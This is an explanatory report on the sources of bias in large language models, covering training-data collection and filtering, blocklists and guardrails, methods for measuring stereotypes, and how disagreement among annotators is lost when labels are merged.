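# Sources of bias in large language models: data collection, annotators, imbalance and deployment

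## What is bias in a language model, and where can it enter?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict what comes next in a passage by training on a very large collection of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models, as are many tools for translation, search and screening job applications. Bias in a language model usually means that the model treats or portrays some groups of people worse than others. For example, it may default to describing nurses as women, or misinterpret a dialect that appears in few of its training texts.

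Bias can enter a language model at several steps. Developers decide which text to collect. Annotators, who may be people or models used in their place, label text and rank answers. Engineers choose how to train the model, and organisations then use it for tasks that its developers may never have tested. It helps to know these steps because a remedy aimed at the wrong one can fail completely.

### How developers make a language model

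Developers gather text, most of it from the public web, then remove duplicates and spam. Many also rank pages by quality and discard those that rank low. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared models built from 25 different data recipes. Some recipes kept only the 10% of documents that a quality-ranking program ranked highest.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, comes next. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow a given passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability, and repeats this over the whole collection. Nobody has to label anything, because the right answer is already in the text. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021) point out in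 *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* that this objective captures the world as the texts present it, which may not be the world people would like.

A pretrained model can continue a passage but often cannot answer a question in a usable form. When Yahia and colleagues tried a question-answering test of bias on early versions of their models, many produced no valid answer, even with five worked examples before the question. Post-training, all the later training that turns the pretrained model into an assistant, fixes this. OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish intermediate versions, goes through a shorter "mid-training" stage on selected text and then three kinds of post-training. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Next, in preference training, annotators choose between pairs of answers, and training makes answers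 like the chosen ones more probable. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training reinforces the successful attempts.

After testing, the developer releases the model as its own product or as a component of other companies' products. Those companies add their own instructions and documents, and their users may differ a good deal from the people who wrote the pretraining text.

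### Systematic error and unfair treatment

Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, without implying blame. Hoiem, in *Data Bias and Fair ML*, a university lecture, gives the usual test, which is whether an estimate stays wrong even with infinitely many samples. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high is biased in this sense, because repeated weighing does not correct the error. Hovy and Prabhumoye call bias itself neither good nor bad, since any sensible reasoner starts with some expectation before seeing evidence. They see a problem when someone keeps the expectation despite contrary evidence or applies it where it does not belong.

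The social sense of bias does carry blame. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural differences in power. It describes the term as subjective and normative, so measurement alone cannot settle whether a given difference counts as bias.

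A model can be free of bias in one sense and not in the other. In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) asked whether an image search for "CEO" should return the same proportion of women, and noted that Google had recently changed its results to show a higher one. The old proportion might have matched the real one and still taught users that chief executives are men. They leave the decision to the people with a stake in it, including those the results affect.

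The survey by Gallegos and colleagues defines both standards formally. Under "replicated distributions", a neutral word must be as probable in the model's writing about a group as it is in some reference collection. Under "equal social group associations", the word must be equally probable for every group. No model can satisfy both when the reference collection is unequal, and a study that reports a "biased" or "unbiased" model relies on one of them, whether or not the choice is stated.

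### Harms of portrayal and harms of allocation

Researchers also classify bias by the harm it does to people. A harm of allocation occurs when a system withholds something of value, such as a job, a loan or medical care. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group, even if nobody loses a job over it. One event can cause both. Suresh and Guttag cite a search engine that showed advertisements about criminal records more often when people searched for African American names. The advertisements demean people with those names, and if a lender acts on the impression, a borrower also loses a loan.

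Gallegos and colleagues divide harms of portrayal into seven kinds, some of which are easy to overlook. A chatbot that answers "I'm sorry to hear that" to a man who mentions being an autistic father insults him without using hostile words. They also count it as a harm of portrayal when software performs worse for speakers of African American English because it fails to recognise their sentences as English. Harms of allocation can be direct, where group membership itself drives the decision, or indirect, where the system relies on something correlated with group membership, such as a postcode.

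Most research on bias in language models has been about how they portray groups of people, since the models produce text. This focus matters more as employers and hospitals use models to help with decisions, because measuring stereotypes in a model's stories does not show how it would rank job applicants.

### Chapman University's four stages and five types

Chapman University's *Bias in AI*, an undated teaching page from the university's AI Hub, offers a simple map of where bias comes from. It has four stages:

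- Data collection: the training data lack diversity or do not represent the people concerned. The example is a company whose past hiring favoured men.
- Data labelling: annotators interpret the same item differently, and their cultural or personal leanings colour subjective labels, such as the mood of a text or the expression on a face.
- Model training: the data are unbalanced, the model's design does not allow for varied inputs, or the optimisation method favours accurate predictions for the majority group.
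- Deployment: a model that looked unbiased in training causes discrimination or exclusion in use, because nobody tested it on diverse inputs or monitored it afterwards.

The page also defines five types of bias. Selection bias arises when the training data do not represent the real population. Chapman uses "confirmation bias" more loosely than psychologists do, to mean relying too much on patterns already in the data. Measurement bias arises when the data differ systematically from what they were meant to measure. Stereotyping bias occurs when a system reinforces harmful stereotypes, as when a translation program makes every nurse "she" and every doctor "he". Out-group homogeneity bias means treating members of underrepresented groups as more alike than they are.

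The page works as an introduction for students, but it is short and covers AI in general. Many of its examples come from hiring algorithms and face recognition; the closest to a language model is a translation program. Its types of bias also overlap. Its example of measurement bias is a model that predicts student success using data only from students who finished an online course. Leaving out the dropouts is selection bias by the page's own definition, because the fault lies in who was sampled. Using arrests as a proxy for crimes, an example from Suresh and Guttag, is a clearer case of measurement bias. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there, and the record is skewed even if it includes every resident.

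The order of the stages also needs adjusting for language models. Collecting data, labelling them, training and deploying is the order for a program that sorts CVs or faces, where each training example needs a label before training can start. A language model's longest training stage, pretraining, uses no labels. Labelling comes between pretraining and preference training, after the model has absorbed whatever associations its text contained. Chapman's "model training" therefore happens at least twice, on different data and with different aims.

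### What the research taxonomies add

*Bias in Computer Systems* (Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, 1996) sorts bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society, technical bias comes from limits in a system's design, and emergent bias appears only once the system is in use, for example when its users change.

Two hypothetical examples in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) show most clearly why fine distinctions between sources of bias are useful. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. In the second, her co-worker trains a model to judge job candidates from their CVs, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. The model rates few women as suitable,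 and this doesn't change when he adds many more women to the data.

The first model had too few examples, while the second had learned from unfair ratings, and every new example came with the same kind of rating. Suresh and Guttag describe this using two functions. One samples people from the population, and the other converts what one cares about (qualification) into what one can record (a rating). More data can fix the sampling but doesn't change how qualification is converted into a rating.

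Their 2019 version named six sources of harm, and the 2021 version has seven. Historical bias is the one most clearly missing from Chapman's list. It arises even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because the data record an unequal world. For example, word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, reproduce the associations between women and occupations found in the decade their text comes from. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups whose words or symptoms mean different things. Researchers studying posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to read them, and learned that some apparently aggressive phrases were lyrics by a local rapper. Learning bias comes from technical choices that widen gaps already in the data. For example, when engineers shrink a model to save memory, it can lose more of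 what it learned about rare cases than about common ones. Evaluation bias comes from testing on unrepresentative data. In two common collections of test photographs, dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images, so a face-analysis program could fail badly on them and still score well overall.

Hovy and Prabhumoye list data, annotation, input representations, models and research design as sources of bias in language technology. Research design lies outside any single model. Most research in the field concerns English, because English has the most data and tools, and each new study adds more. In a random sample of tweets from 2013, researchers counted 31 languages, and about two thirds of them had no treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up. Later projects have filled much of that gap. But no test will reveal a bias against a language or group that nobody thought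 to study.

Gallegos and colleagues, drawing on this earlier work, return to four sources: training data, model, evaluation and deployment. They add that in systems that generate text, the procedure for choosing among probable words can itself increase bias. The table compares the schemes.

| Where bias enters | Chapman University | Suresh and Guttag | Hovy and Prabhumoye | Gallegos and colleagues |
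|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unequal world behind the data | no separate stage | historical | input representations | training data |
| Who or what the data include | data collection | representation | data | training data |
| Labels and other recorded measures | data labelling | measurement | annotation | training data |
| The training method | model training | aggregation, learning | models | model |
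| Testing | part of deployment | evaluation | research design | evaluation |
| Use | deployment | deployment | research design | deployment |
| The choice of what to study | none | none | research design | none |

The fit is rough. Suresh and Guttag warn that their categories are not mutually exclusive, and Hovy and Prabhumoye find that biases from sampling and labelling usually interact and are hard to tell apart. But the scheme is still in use, and Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, extend Suresh and Guttag's list to nine sources to cover systems that act on their own outputs.

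### Three ways of measuring bias

The most common measure for pretrained models is the stereotype score. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers in the United States to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and kept 1,508 pairs after checking. In one pair, the first sentence describes an important discovery as "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the second replaces "female" with "male". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so 50% means no overall preference. Three models widely used in 2020 scored between 60.5% and 67%.

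*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) keeps the group fixed and varies the description. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". A model that picked words at random would score 50% and look perfectly fair, so the absurd option is there to test competence. Five small, more recent models that Yahia and colleagues tested in 2026 scored between 61% and 63.5% on StereoSet, above the 50% that would indicate no bias.

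The computation hides a difficulty. A model may find a sentence about John likelier than one about Shaniqua simply because "John" is the commoner name. Nangia and colleagues avoided this by scoring only the words that the two sentences share, given the name. That worked for the models of 2020, which filled in blanks using the words on both sides. Today's chatbots read from left to right, and the formula for such models in *MASCRDM* (2026), a paper on compliance checks during training, adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in each sentence:

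score(sentence) = Σ log p(word | all the words before it)

The sum includes the name, so the name's frequency slips back in.

Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, found a more serious problem. They measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B assigns to "are good at math" after "Boys" and after "Girls". The average log-probabilities per token were −3.15 and −2.82. Numbers closer to zero mean more probable, so the model seemed to favour girls. But "are bad at math" was also more probable after "Girls", at −2.78 against −3.26 after "Boys". These results contradict each other if they are read as a belief about mathematics. The model probably just assigns either phrase a higher probability after "Girls". Across nine model set-ups and four languages, between 17% and 30% of the stereotypes produced contradictions of this sort. The proposed correction takes the gap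 between boys and girls for "good" and subtracts the gap for "bad", which gives −0.33 − (−0.48) = +0.15, a small lean towards the usual stereotype about boys. A stereotype score from single pairs is therefore weak evidence about any one stereotype. It is more useful for comparing versions of a model on the same test, though only for the stereotypes in that test. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) judges those in CrowS-Pairs to be American.

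A matched-pair test compares a model's answers instead of its probabilities. The tester sends the same request twice and changes only a group cue, such as a name, a pronoun or a dialect. In an illustration from Gallegos and colleagues, a model advises a male data engineer on finding useful data sources and a female one on developing technical skills, as if she still lacked them. Because only the cue changes, it must account for any consistent difference over many repetitions. The tester must still judge which differences are unfair, since a doctor, for example, may have good reason to ask a woman and a man different questions about the same chest pain.

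To study longer writing, researchers ask a model for hundreds of stories or biographies and then count which words accompany which group, look words up in a prepared list, or have a second program score each text for hostility or sentiment. This method comes closest to what users see, and it can reveal patterns that no single answer shows, such as a group that hardly ever appears. Its weak point is that the scoring program can itself be biased. Gallegos and colleagues report that programs for detecting toxic language wrongly flag tweets in African American English more often than tweets in standard English, and a study that relied on such a program would carry that error into its results.

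Matched-pair tests and free-text counts both yield rates, and the simplest standard for comparing them is statistical parity, which requires the same outcome, or the same attribute, to occur at the same rate for each group. Suppose a model shortlists 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women. The rates are 40% and 30%, and parity would require 32 women. Researchers usually allow some tolerance, so a gap of one percentage point does not count as a failure. Suresh and Guttag consider such a standard reasonable in hiring, where the law forbids employers to weigh gender or ethnicity, and wrong in medicine, where both can bear on a diagnosis. Parity between two groups also does not guarantee parity for the smaller groups within them. A model can shortlist women and men at equal rates, and older and younger applicants at equal rates, and still pass over most older women.

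## What does the collection of training text leave out?

A language model learns from text that someone wrote, that a crawler (a program that copies web pages) reached, and that the developer's filters let through. Each step leaves some people out. Pretraining collections now contain trillions of tokens, so nobody reads what the filters discard. Researchers find out who is missing by running the same filters on text whose writers or subjects they can identify.

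### Who writes, and what crawlers reach

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that an active minority of users produces most of the web's content, and that people from rich Western countries are overrepresented in that minority. The sources that developers prize are narrower still. OpenAI built the training text for its 2019 model GPT-2 from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted for. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 1% of the 311,000 websites in an open copy of that collection supplied 75% of the documents. British and American news sites ranked highest. Of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia, seven were American presidents and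 only one, Queen Victoria, was a woman.

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of monthly web snapshots. Its crawler starts from a list of addresses that volunteers first compiled in 2008, so the archive isn't a random sample. Ziems and colleagues describe it as heavy in wikis, news and blogs, and especially in English text. Convenience explains much of its popularity. Zubair Shafiq, a computer scientist at UC Davis, says in the University of California's *Three fixes for AI's bias problem* that developers short of time and money "basically use whatever data they can most easily get their hands on".

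English from outside the rich countries is scarce even at the collection stage. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a widely used collection that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot. About half of the pages they sampled were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages there were 340 from India and three from Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where a writer lives, since someone in Lagos may rent a server in Virginia, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

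### Recognising a page as English

Next, a language identification program estimates how likely each page is to be in English. C4 includes only pages that its program rated at least 99% likely to be in English.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested four such programs and six quality filters on 10.3 million websites that had an "about me" or "about us" page. It used those pages to infer each site's subject and country and, for individuals, the writer's occupation. The language programs sometimes gave low scores to English pages from countries where English is not the main language, because the programs treat each page as having only one language. Online shops also scored low, since a list of product names doesn't look much like English prose. The study probably understates the losses, because it had already excluded every page that one of the programs rated below 50%, which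 removed the writers who fared worst.

Ziems and colleagues add that this step removes minority dialects and small languages, on which identification programs are unreliable.

### What a quality filter measures

The best-studied quality filter is the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish good text, which it took from books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit, from ordinary text, which it took from random web pages. The classifier then scored every other page by its probability of belonging with the good text, so "quality" meant resemblance to those three sources. Pages with high scores were more likely to enter the corpus.

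Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they could match to census data by postcode. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points above pieces about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The scores did not correspond to ratings of news sites for factual accuracy or to literary prizes.

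This is measurement bias, because the filter records resemblance where its makers wanted quality.

Other filters define quality differently and so remove different text. The makers of Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, used simple rules about length, repetition and symbols. When Lucy and colleagues applied those rules, they removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. They also removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors' pages. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia. More recently, according to Ziems and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 used a language model to assess text against a written definition of quality. Other developers choose the classifier whose output yields the best scores on general knowledge tests. This does improve scores, but the tests contain hardly any dialect,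 so developers can't tell from the scores when a filter removes it.

### Three biases in one filter

Suppose that a dialect makes up 10% of all written text, and that a filter keeps 20% of the texts in that dialect and 60% of the rest. Out of 1,000 texts, 100 are in the dialect and 20 of them survive. Of the other 900, 540 survive. The dialect's share of the corpus is then

20 / (20 + 540) ≈ 3.6%

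The fall from 10% to 3.6% is selection bias, caused here by measurement bias. The filter scores a well-argued post in the dialect below a dull one in standard English because the dull one looks more like Wikipedia. A developer can recover the missing texts by dropping the filter or replacing it with a fairer measure of quality.

A corpus containing every text ever written would still contain historical bias. If few speakers of a dialect become judges because schools and employers have long held them back, texts that report this accurately will link the dialect with badly paid work.

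A developer could keep the filter and restore the 10% share by including each of the 20 remaining dialect texts three times, which gives 60 texts out of 600. This would not bring back the 80 dialect texts that the filter removed, and the 20 that remain are the ones that look most like Wikipedia.

### Blocklists and toxicity classifiers

The makers of C4 discarded every page that contained any word on a blocklist, a list of banned words originally written to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. They found that the list had removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled as White-aligned. Only 31% of a sample of removed pages fell into largely sexual groups. The others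 included pages about medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed.

Toxicity classifiers are trained on examples of abusive text and score whole sentences or documents, so they should handle context better than blocklists. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran three of them, along with two blocklists and two quality filters, on text from the August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They identified people named in the text and used Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Each toxicity classifier removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group, but all three removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than those of Western men.

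The two quality filters had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. One, modelled on Reddit-linked pages, removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women. By Stranisci and Hardmeier's own figures, this filter would raise women's share of all named people from about 21% to 25%, although they stress the losses among women. The greater imbalance existed before any filtering, when men were mentioned almost four times as often as women. Some of that gap comes from the method, because the databases used to identify people cover more men.

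The choice of classifier also matters more than one would expect. Of the sentences that one toxicity classifier flagged, another flagged only 36%.

### African American Language in pretraining corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open pretraining corpora for African American Language, their name for African American English. A classifier assigned 0.18% of documents to it in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, and 0.007% in the original RedPajama. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the share was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000. These shares are tiny, though the right share is hard to determine because many speakers write standard English in public.

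The team then asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to read 1,054 texts from C4. The readers judged that 51% of the texts in filtered C4 with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others were social media posts by companies imitating the dialect. About 12% of the documents that the classifier had picked out of filtered C4 shared long runs of words with hip hop lyrics. Training on C4 thus exposes a model to little of the dialect, and much of that is song lyrics or imitation.

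Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. They took pages from RedPajama-v2 that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language and an equal number that it rated as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language pages lower scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good text, which counts against the idea that the dialect is absent mainly because it doesn't resemble Wikipedia.

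The direction of this result is probably right, but its size is uncertain. The White Mainstream pages were about 50% longer on average, and Gururangan and colleagues had found that length alone can raise a quality score. The classifier is a bigger worry, because when the three readers checked C4 texts that it had rated above 90%, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the texts it picked out were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a good filter should remove. Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier for their 42% figure, so the same doubt applies to it.

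### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) compares four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are classifiers that screen what users send to a deployed model and what it answers. The filters were Hatebase (a list of slurs), the Shutterstock list (the blocklist of mainly sexual terms used for C4), the toxicity classifier used to filter the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT (a classifier trained on text from banned Reddit forums). The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, from a research project on safety testing.

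The sample came from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl. These contained 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, and the team calculated how often each filter flagged different groups within that set.

| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
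| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often, but only one of the four filters did. The three guardrails and that filter also flagged women more often than men; for the Shutterstock list, the rates were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men.

The calculation includes only sentences that had already set off at least one filter, so it doesn't show that the Shutterstock list removes three quarters of what the web says about transgender people. Leaving out unflagged sentences can also make a filter's rates differ between groups when its overall rates are the same. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, a sexual blocklist flags 20 sentences about each group. A slur list flags 20 other sentences about the first group and 5 about the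 second. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is 20 out of 40 (50%) for the first group and 20 out of 25 (80%) for the second, although it flagged 2% of all sentences about each group.

The guardrails were not used to choose the sentences, so this problem affects their figures less. It still affects them because their results match those of the Shutterstock list more closely than those of any other filter, and a set of sentences full of sexual vocabulary will raise their rates too. A count over all sentences, flagged or not, would show how much of the difference is real.

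Some regional results look even more extreme. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention Central America, against 26.2% for other regions. But the comparison included any region with at least 50 sentences, and a few dozen sentences from a handful of websites can produce a very high or very low rate.

The audit also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters flagged and 91.3% of the content that guardrails flagged. One flagged sentence that they would have kept came from a review of a story's characters and described a lesbian and a drag queen.

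The panel was only two students, who gave the same answer 85% of the time. Their kappa was 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team also deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. These tend to be borderline, so 88.5% is probably too high for filtered text in general. The result is still strong evidence that these filters remove a good deal of text that a reader would find harmless.

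### A slant that filters leave in place

Filters screen out bad pages, but some distortions lie in pages that have nothing wrong with them. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan studied age because they could check it against official records. The United States census shows no systematic age difference between working women and working men. But when the researchers examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites, women looked younger than men in every collection.

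Text also links men with old age. One study measured how strongly GPT-2 Large associated each of 3,495 occupations and social roles with men and with old age. The correlation between the two was 0.87, so roles more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with old age. Eight other language models gave similar results.

In June 2024 the team also had ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for people with male and female names across 54 occupations. On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés, older applicants did better, and the advantage of age was larger for men, but young women scored above young men. Later models may behave differently. OpenAI had post-trained GPT-4o mini, so it is impossible to tell from the résumés how much of the slant came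 from web text.

The study covers two different biases, both of which show women as younger than men. On the film database IMDb, actresses and other female celebrities were 6.5 years younger than the men. This is historical bias, because those are real ages and the data accurately reflect whom the entertainment industry features. For ordinary occupations, however, online images misrepresented people's real ages. Google Images showed men in sales as older than women, although the women were older in every census year the study examined. The study compared whole industries because the census figures do not break down single occupations by both age and gender.

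Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that the slant may arise because men write most of Reddit and Wikipedia, and that text from a more balanced group of writers might help, but they did not test this. If women describe women as men do, a balanced sample would have the same slant. A blocklist would not help in either case, because a sentence about a young nurse contains no banned word. According to Stanford University (2025), the researchers criticise technology companies for relying too much on simplistic filtering.

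### The case for filtering

Unfiltered web text contains a lot of pornography, hate speech, private details and duplicate pages. Ziems and colleagues criticize how filters treat minorities, but they also report that filtering produces models that are safer, perform better and cost less to train.

Filtering can also protect the groups whose text it removes. In the samples studied by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the occupation that harm filters removed most often for Western women was "pornographic actor". Keeping those sentences would have increased mentions of women but also taught the model to connect women with pornography. Deas and colleagues found that the C4 blocklist removed ordinary dialect, but also many texts that their readers considered demeaning to African Americans. The readers still judged 24.5% of the remaining texts to be stereotyped, though they agreed little about which ones.

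Developers can't rely on quality filters to remove harmful text. The filter modelled on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the harmful ones. However, earlier research cited by Stranisci and Hardmeier found that models trained without toxic text are worse at recognising it.

Researchers disagree about how to filter harmful text. Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists altogether. Dolma's developers kept a toxicity classifier but first checked how it treated different dialects of English, and Stranisci and colleagues want every developer to publish how often its filters flag each group. Few developers publish anything close to that. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention filtering harmful text. Nearly everything known about whose writing filters remove therefore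 comes from open corpora, and the companies behind the most widely used chatbots may filter quite differently.

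## What is lost when annotators disagree?

Annotators label the examples used to train the toxicity classifiers that remove text from pretraining data, and they choose between answers for preference training. They often disagree. Developers usually merge their labels into one by majority vote or averaging, and the merged label doesn't show who dissented or why.

### Why careful people label the same text differently

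*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement to the text, the task and the annotator. Some texts support more than one reading, especially short posts taken out of context. "You're finished" could be a threat to a rival or congratulations to a runner. Instructions can be vague, so annotators told to mark "harmful" comments must decide for themselves whether swearing counts. People also agree less when they rate on a fine scale than when they answer a yes-or-no question. Annotators make mistakes, and some rush to earn more. Others read carefully and still disagree because their experience and values differ.

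These causes are hard to separate, partly because people also disagree with themselves. In research that Xu and Jurgens cite, annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

An annotator's habits become clear only over many labels. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each decision. The team trained a classifier to identify the annotator from a label and its explanation, after removing much of the influence of the sentences being judged. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time when given the average of 50 responses from the same person.

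Asking annotators how sure they are doesn't reliably reveal which texts are contested. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), which covers 1,000 texts, reports a correlation of only −0.09 between annotators' confidence and the size of their disagreement.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose that Ana and Ben each label 100 comments as offensive or not. Both mark the same 20 as offensive, both leave 60 unmarked, and each marks 10 that the other does not. They agree on 80% of the comments. But each marked 30% of them, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on

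0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.58

or 58%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The correction matters most for rare labels. If Ana and Ben both marked the same 2 comments, and each marked 10 that the other did not, they would still agree on 80%. But they would be expected to agree on 79% by chance, so kappa would fall to about 0.05.

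Kappa values well below 1 are normal for tasks that require judgement. Kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 between pairs of the four annotators that Chen and colleagues studied. Many teams treat a low value as a sign of poor work, and retrain annotators until they agree more. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, object that this assumes a single right answer, which a question about offensiveness may not have. Kappa also doesn't capture the pattern of disagreement. It would be 0.52 whether Ana and Ben's 20 disagreements were scattered mistakes or all involved jokes in a dialect that only Ben speaks.

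### What a majority vote removes

Suppose that 20% of annotators hold a view that the rest reject. In a random panel of three, they form the majority if two or three of the members hold it:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If 20% of annotators hold a minority view and a majority vote decides each label, a randomly chosen panel of three will choose the minority's label 10.4% of the time. This falls to 5.8% with a panel of five and about 1.2% with a panel of eleven. Hiring more annotators per item therefore makes the minority view less likely to appear in the final labels.

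Majority voting reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each annotator has a 20% chance of making a mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a panel of five reaches the right answer 94.2% of the time. But voting also overrules dissenters who have noticed something the others missed, and the vote count is the same as when the dissenters are wrong. Voting also can't correct a bias that most annotators share.

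Making the panel match the population doesn't solve this, because a group that makes up 13% of the country will make up about 13% of the panel and lose most votes. Two people involved in the same research drew different conclusions about this in TDWI's press release *New Research Warns of AI Bias Dangers*. Phelim Bradley, head of the recruitment platform Prolific, called for nationally representative annotators, which his company supplies. David Jurgens, who co-wrote the study, warned that representative samples would still marginalise some groups unless developers also accounted for the differences between them.

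### Who does the labelling, and who writes the instructions

Developers rarely report who labelled their data. Pei and Jurgens cite a 2020 review of 63 datasets of offensive language, only 12 of which included detailed information about the annotators.

Available evidence suggests that annotators differ from the public in several ways. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites evidence that people who don't speak African American English are overrepresented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Academic projects often use whoever is available. For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), three Polish psychology students working as unpaid interns rated questionnaire items in English.

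Large AI companies hire annotators through outside vendors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) draws on press reports to describe teams concentrated in particular regions, low take-home pay, and vendors that charge clients far more than they pay workers. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) Public reports don't show which of these workers rank answers for which model. Pay affects the labels. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that poor working conditions make annotators less consistent, especially on detailed rating scales.

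The people running a project write the instructions, and so decide which readings count as mistakes. The Polish students worked from a written handbook and practised on 20 items first. Such training makes labels more consistent, but it also teaches annotators to apply the researchers' definitions instead of their own. Instructions can also reduce bias. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that it was probably in African American English.

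### Dialect, beliefs and toxicity labels

The 2019 study examined several widely used hate speech datasets, in which tweets with features of African American English tended to have higher toxicity labels. Tweets in the dialect were up to twice as likely as others to be labeled offensive by classifiers trained on these data. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) reports that such classifiers flag up to 46% of harmless text in the dialect. The annotators judged words without knowing how the writer's community uses them. These classifiers are now outdated, but the same problem can affect the training data of other models.

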